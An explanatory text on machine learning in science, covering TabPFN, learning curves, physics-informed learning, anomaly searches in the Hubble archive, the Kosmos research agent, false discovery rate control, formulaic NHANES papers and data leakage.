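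TabPFN is never told which random process made a table, so it does best on average by weighing up all the processes that could have made it. This is Bayesian prediction. If D is the set of rows with known answers,

P(answer | D) = the sum, over all processes, of P(answer | process) × P(process | D).

Suppose there were only two processes, equally common in training. In one, illness rises steeply with age, and in the other age has no effect. If a table's known rows are four times as likely under the first process, its probability is 80 percent and the second's is 20 percent. If the first gives an elderly patient a 90 percent chance of illness and the second gives 50 percent, the prediction is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent. Training pushes TabPFN's answers toward this result, although the model doesn't carry out the sum. The answers therefore depend on which artificial tables the developers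 chose, and so does the model's confidence in them, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains. If a real table comes from a process unlike any in training, the model may give wrong answers with high confidence.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where the best method for each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 at classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based program at its default settings. This scale magnifies small differences. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat rivals that had four hours for tuning, though it had a graphics card, which didn't help the others. It matched CatBoost's accuracy with half as many training rows. Once trained, however, CatBoost makes a single prediction in 0.0002 seconds,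 compared with 0.2 seconds for TabPFN on a table of 10,000 rows.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest version of the company's model, which handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. In the company's own tests, the model's best variant ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Conventional neural networks, tuned and combined for each task, still did better on very large tables, on predicting later periods from earlier ones, and on predicting for a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them at both kinds of prediction.

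Independent tests on medical data are less favorable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* gives its finding in its title. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these scores for the previous version, TabPFN-3:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
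| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

TabPFN-3's leads on the first three datasets are roughly within the reported margins of error, but its losses on the two intensive-care databases are several times larger than the margins. Someone with a small table has good reason to try TabPFN first, while a hospital with many thousands of records should test both.

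### How much data is enough

A common way to estimate how much data a model needs is to train it on samples of increasing size and fit a learning curve to its errors:

error ≈ a·n^(−b) + c.

Here n is the number of examples, a sets the scale of the error, and b sets how quickly it falls. The error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind is c, for example because some labels are wrong or the data lacks a needed measurement. With b = 0.5, four times the data halves the part of the error above c. If a = 2 and c = 0.05, the error is 25 percent with 100 examples, 15 percent with 400 and 10 percent with 1,600. It never falls below 5 percent, so at some point money is better spent on correcting labels or measuring something new than on collecting more of the same data.

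Real curves differ by task. As Brown and colleagues enlarged AlphaEarth's training data, its accuracy at mapping African cropland leveled off somewhere between 100 million and a billion observations, while its accuracy on American trees showed no obvious limit. Ball and colleagues trained 395 models on satellite data to find the best use of a computing budget. According to the formulas they fitted, ten times as much computing is best spent on about 4.3 times as much data and a model about 2.3 times as large. Three much bigger models then scored about as well as the formulas predicted. But Ball and colleagues don't claim that the formulas apply to other kinds of model. The formulas also concern unlabeled satellite data, which is plentiful, so a forester can't use them to work out how many trees to identify on foot.

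A single curve can also hide errors in the long tail. In the collection of 100,000 mole photographs and a dozen of a rare tumor, a model that gets every tumor wrong can be 99.99 percent accurate overall. Each group has its own curve and its own n. With b = 0.5, halving a group's reducible error would take four times as many photographs of it, which means 300,000 more for moles and 36 more for the tumor.

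### Adding what is already known

When no more examples exist, existing knowledge can make up for some of the missing data. The National Science and Technology Council's own example of a knowledge source, the law of gravity, is a convenient one to work through. Suppose a camera records the height of a falling stone at five moments, each with some error. A flexible curve could pass through all five points and still wobble absurdly between them. Physics-informed learning prevents this by choosing the curve that minimizes

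data error + λ × violation of the law.

The data error is the average squared distance between the curve and the measured heights. The violation is the average squared difference between the curve's downward acceleration and 9.8 meters per second squared. The program can compute this difference at any moment, even one with no measurement. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the law counts relative to the data.

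A simplified version shows the effect of λ. Suppose the noisy measurements alone suggest an acceleration of 13. The program then looks for the value x that minimizes (x − 13)² + λ(x − 9.8)², and the answer is

x = (13 + 9.8λ) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0, the program does not use the law and returns 13. With λ = 1 it returns 11.4, and with λ = 9 it returns 10.1, close to the true value. If λ is too small, noise in the data distorts the result.

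A large λ does harm when the law is wrong. A falling feather soon stops speeding up because of air resistance, so its measurements might suggest an acceleration of 0.5. With λ = 9, the program would estimate 8.9. More measurements wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 0.5, to which the program already gives too little weight. One safeguard is to hold back some measurements and choose the λ whose estimate predicts them best, though with five points this is a weak test. Another is to add a term for air resistance to the law and estimate its strength from the data.

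An ontology contains relations rather than equations, but a program can turn some of them into penalties. Every finch is a bird, so if an image classifier gives a 70 percent chance that a photograph shows a finch and a 50 percent chance that it shows a bird, training can penalize the 20-point difference. The relations can also help a model apply what it has learned about related species to a species with only twelve photographs. However, one wrong link in an ontology can misclassify everything beneath it, while the errors from a slightly wrong physical law are often small.

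A knowledge graph stores individual facts as links between things, such as "this species belongs to this genus". AlphaEarth's developers used one, Wikidata, to match millions of recorded sightings of plants, animals and fungi with Wikipedia articles about them. They then trained the model to give a place an embedding similar to that of the text about what lives there. This task had a weight of 0.001 in training, compared with 1 for reconstructing the measurements. On some of the tests, accuracy had leveled off before the developers added the text.

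## Extracting findings from data and checking that they are true

Some things are so rare that researchers can't collect enough examples to train an ordinary classifier. Published samples of edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are young planetary systems seen from the side, contain at most about 25. A telescope archive may hold others among millions of pictures of ordinary galaxies.

### Searching for rare objects

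A program can search without examples by ranking items according to how unusual they are. One common method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate an item from all the others. An odd item usually needs only a few. But camera faults are odd too, so they often rank at the top. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a scientist can correct this by labeling a few well-chosen items.

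In *Astronomaly* (2020), Lochner and Bassett described a program that asks the user to rate how interesting some of the top items are, with 5 as the highest score. The program then predicts how the user would score the rest. Items that resemble low-scoring ones drop down the list, so after a few rounds the user sees far fewer camera faults.

AnomalyMatch, a newer tool from the European Space Agency (ESA), trains a neural network directly on the images. The network learns from unlabeled images as well as labeled ones (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, *AnomalyMatch*, 2025). It first classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabeled image, such as a mirror image. If it is at least 95 percent confident, it is trained to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. The program then ranks the unlabeled images, the user marks some of the top ones as interesting or ordinary, and the network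 trains again. One or two labeled examples of a camera fault are usually enough to move similar images down the list.

In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) used the tool to search small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. They started with three pictures of edge-on protoplanetary disks and a set of ordinary images. In the early rankings they found colliding galaxies and other oddities, which they added to the training set until it had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images. The final training took less than four hours, and scoring all 99.6 million images took two and a half days.

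They then took the 5,000 images with the highest scores. These showed only 1,339 separate objects, because the archive often contains several cutouts of the same one. O'Ryan classified the objects by eye, with help from published papers. These included 629 merging galaxies, 140 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) and 43 objects that fit no category. Another 163 were ordinary, which leaves 1,176 anomalies. The press release, ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), reports more than 1,300 "true anomalies", apparently by including the ordinary galaxies.

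O'Ryan and Gómez found no earlier reference to 811 of the objects. That count seems to include ordinary galaxies, and their table of categories implies about 750 new anomalies. They did not model the possible lenses or observe them again, so those remain candidates. They found no new protoplanetary disks, the original target of the search.

Nobody knows how many anomalies it missed, because nobody has looked through the rest of the archive. Checking a random sample would hardly help. If one in 100,000 of the remaining images showed an anomaly, a person would have to look at about 100,000 images to find one, and nearly 1,000 more would remain.

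A test on about 65,000 galaxies that volunteers had already classified gives a rough idea of how many anomalies AnomalyMatch misses. At least 95 percent of the volunteers had called 289 of these galaxies odd, and Gómez and colleagues found 154 of the 289 among the program's 2,000 top-ranked galaxies. When they lowered the threshold to 80 percent agreement, 2,050 galaxies counted as odd, and the top 2,000 included 662 of them. The program gave low scores to ring galaxies, probably because its training set contained none. It found a lensed quasar in the Hubble archive without being trained on any, but lensed quasars look somewhat like other lenses. O'Ryan and Gómez expect it to miss anomalies with shapes unlike anything in its training set, and those might be the most important discoveries.

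Other searches have the same problem. *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026) warns that astronomers who inspect only a trained model's top candidates may overlook unusual lenses, and recommends also using a tool that needs few labels. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) describes a search of images from ESA's Euclid telescope that combined two such tools and found 799 candidates. Retraining became unstable after about 1,800 labels, which limited how much human feedback the software could use.

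### Programs that choose their own hypotheses

AnomalyMatch finds objects for astronomers to interpret, while other programs, built on language models, try to draw conclusions from a dataset themselves. An early test of this ability, *DiscoveryBench* (2024), gives a program some data and a question, such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. The program has to find the relationship between the variables and the conditions under which it holds. According to the survey *LLM4SR* (2025), the benchmark has 264 tasks from more than 20 published papers and 903 artificial tasks. *AstaBench* (2025) later included it in a wider set of tests for scientific agents. Scores on the tasks from papers measure agreement with published answers, which may have been in the model's training data, so they are weak evidence that a program's new findings would be true.

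Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, works on open questions. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analyzing the data and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

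In one run, Kosmos investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease begins, are so vulnerable to aging. It wrote code to compare gene activity in these neurons and hardier ones, using data from the brains of mice of different ages, and found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable cells. A literature search showed that the gene makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then tested whether the gene's activity fell with age and found that it did.

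The next hypothesis was that other flippases made up for the loss, but nine related genes had declined as well. Kosmos therefore proposed that the fat molecules end up on the outside of the cell, where they signal immune cells to eat it. If so, the immune cells' genes for detecting and eating such cells should become more active with age, and Kosmos found that they did.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the program's code or citations. The experts supported 85.5 percent of the statements about data analyses, 82.1 percent of those about the literature, and 57.9 percent of those that interpreted the results. The last figure implies 11 out of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does worse at interpretation because it tends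 to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

An expert could support a data statement by getting the same result from the same data. This shows that the program calculated correctly, but a correct calculation can still pick up a chance pattern. New data is a better test, and people have applied it to only some of the findings. The four that Mitchener and colleagues present as new contributions had reached different stages:

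| Finding | Check | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The blood protein SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart | People analyzed the same data and got nearly the same result | How it works; lab tests were under way |
| A DNA variant protects against diabetes through the gene *SSR1* | Other genetic databases link the variant to the gene and the gene to diabetes | The proposed chain of events in the pancreas |
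| Proteins around neurons decline after tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, builds up | Separate patient data show a decline in the related genes | The exact timing |
| Flippases decline in aging entorhinal neurons | Another group's mouse data and human brain data show the same trend | That immune cells eat the neurons as a result |

White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) report in *How We Built Kosmos* that several drug companies use an improved version of Edison's program. They also announced a paper in *Nature* on a complete discovery campaign, including laboratory work, that led from a disease to a new therapy. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two analyses of old data, because an experiment can prove a hypothesis wrong. But one success doesn't show how often the program's other ideas would pass experimental tests.

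ESA paid for AnomalyMatch with public money. Edison is a commercial spin-out of the nonprofit FutureHouse. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Edison's partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

### Why bigger searches produce more false findings

Suppose a program tests 1,000 possible links between habits and diseases, of which 50 are real. Each real link has an 80 percent chance of passing the test (the test's power), so about 40 pass. The other 950 each have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so about 48 of those pass too. The share of findings that are false is

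47.5 / (47.5 + 40) = 54 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many of the links were real. If 500 of the 1,000 had been real, 400 true links and 25 false ones would pass, and only 6 percent of the findings would be false. Researchers usually test their best ideas first, so a larger search tends to add worse ones. If the next 1,000 links included only 10 real ones, the program would gain 8 true findings and about 50 false ones.

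Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument about science as a whole. He wrote that findings are less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully beforehand. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that his proof was partly circular because his model allowed even good studies to provide only modest evidence, but they agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected. The calculation above has a related weakness. It treats a result that barely passes the 5 percent threshold the same as one that passes easily, although the second is much more likely to be true.

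False discovery rate control takes this difference into account. It uses each result's p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real link. The standard version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ (rank / number of tests) × 5 percent.

It accepts that result and all those above it in the list. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted findings will be false. If the 50 real links are all equally strong, this leaves about 14 true findings and one false one. The researcher avoids nearly all the false findings but loses 26 of the 40 true ones.

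Retesting the 88 findings on new data of the same size works better. About 32 of the 40 true links would pass again, along with only two or three of the false ones. Researchers who can't collect more data often keep part of what they have out of the search and use it for the retest, but real links are then harder to detect in either part.

Both methods depend on researchers accurately reporting how many tests they ran. If a researcher tests 1,000 links, chance alone would produce about one with a p-value of 0.001 or lower. Reported by itself, that link would look like strong evidence, and a correction for a single test would not change its p-value. Held-out data can mislead in the same way. If someone tries 20 false hypotheses on it, one will pass on average, and a reader who hears only about that one will think it has survived an independent check.

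### The flood of papers from one health survey

This seems to have happened on a large scale with NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The latest round has more than 700 variables, and free software can load them straight into an analysis program. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers from the past decade that linked a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

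Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different statistically significant link or retested an earlier one. None had corrected for the others' tests. Suchak and colleagues did so with a stricter form of false discovery rate control, designed for variables that may be related to each other. It adjusts each p-value as follows, where m is the number of tests:

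adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / rank.

With 28 tests, this correction multiplies each p-value by about 110 and divides it by its rank. The link with inflammatory bowel disease had a p-value of 0.002 and ranked 13th, so its adjusted value was 0.017 and it passed. The link with muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, which gave 0.059, so it failed. Of the 28 links, 13 passed. The other 15 may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than their papers implied.

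Even 13 may be too many, because the correction covers only published tests and nobody knows how many others researchers ran and discarded. If they had run 100 tests in all, and the 72 unpublished ones had given weaker results, the adjusted value for bowel disease would be 0.08 and that link would fail too.

There were also signs that researchers had chosen data to suit the result. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Neither choice proves misconduct, but trying different ranges of years is another way to run extra tests without counting them.

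Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated papers, explain much of the increase. The timing fits, but they didn't show who or what had written any particular paper. Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that such papers have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. Among other remedies, Suchak and colleagues propose that data providers require researchers to obtain and cite an application number, as the UK Biobank does. Readers could then compare a paper with what its authors had planned to study.

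### When the test data leaks into training

A second kind of false finding comes from machine learning models that seem to predict better than they do. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) examines research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It focuses mainly on data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it should not have.

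Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient and divides the scans at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients will have scans in both. A model can then score well by recognizing patients it has already seen, without learning much about the disease. If it is right about 60 percent of new patients but always right about familiar ones, and 30 percent of the test scans come from familiar patients, its score will be

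0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 percent.

The hospital would expect 72 percent accuracy with new patients but get 60 percent. Filling in missing values before dividing the data can cause a subtler leak, because the estimates in the training set then draw on the test set. A variable that reveals the outcome being predicted can also cause one, such as a prescription that doctors write only after making the diagnosis.

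Running the same code on the same data won't expose any of these mistakes, because it will produce 72 percent every time. To find them, someone has to examine how the researchers divided the data or try the model on patients from elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore use "reproducibility" to mean more than getting the same numbers again.

### Can automated systems keep an honest count?

Automation could also make the count more reliable. People forget or hide failed tests, while a program can log every test and easily repeat an analysis many times. Kosmos does some of this. It links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it, and an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks. Readers can find problems in the log that an ordinary paper might leave out. In the SOD2 study, for example, one planned check failed because of a series of software errors, and Kosmos then used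 a different method, which supported the finding.

A log helps only if someone uses it to correct the results. Kosmos corrected for the number of proteins it tested in the SOD2 study. In the diabetes study, it searched several databases for signs that any of 12 proteins controlled a group of genes and reported one match with a p-value of 0.042. If that value is uncorrected, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 40 percent of the time.

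The log of one run also does not record the other runs. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of their seven discoveries, including the SOD2 and diabetes findings, gave different results depending on how they had prepared the data, but they did not publish those results. Kosmos is also sensitive to the wording of its goal, so a user could keep rewording it until an attractive answer appeared, and the final report would show only the last attempt. A complete count would need a record of every run on a dataset, which the data's provider may be better able to keep than the user.

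Mitchener and colleagues had Kosmos's data-analysis agent repeat two of the analyses several times on the original data. It reached the same conclusions, but reusing that data couldn't rule out a chance pattern in it. The version they tested couldn't fetch public datasets by itself, and people carried out the checks on new data.

People also have to decide which findings to check this way. A typical run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each. If a fifth of the claims are wrong, as in the experts' sample, each run contains 15 to 20 errors. Mitchener and colleagues knew of no automatic way to pick them out.
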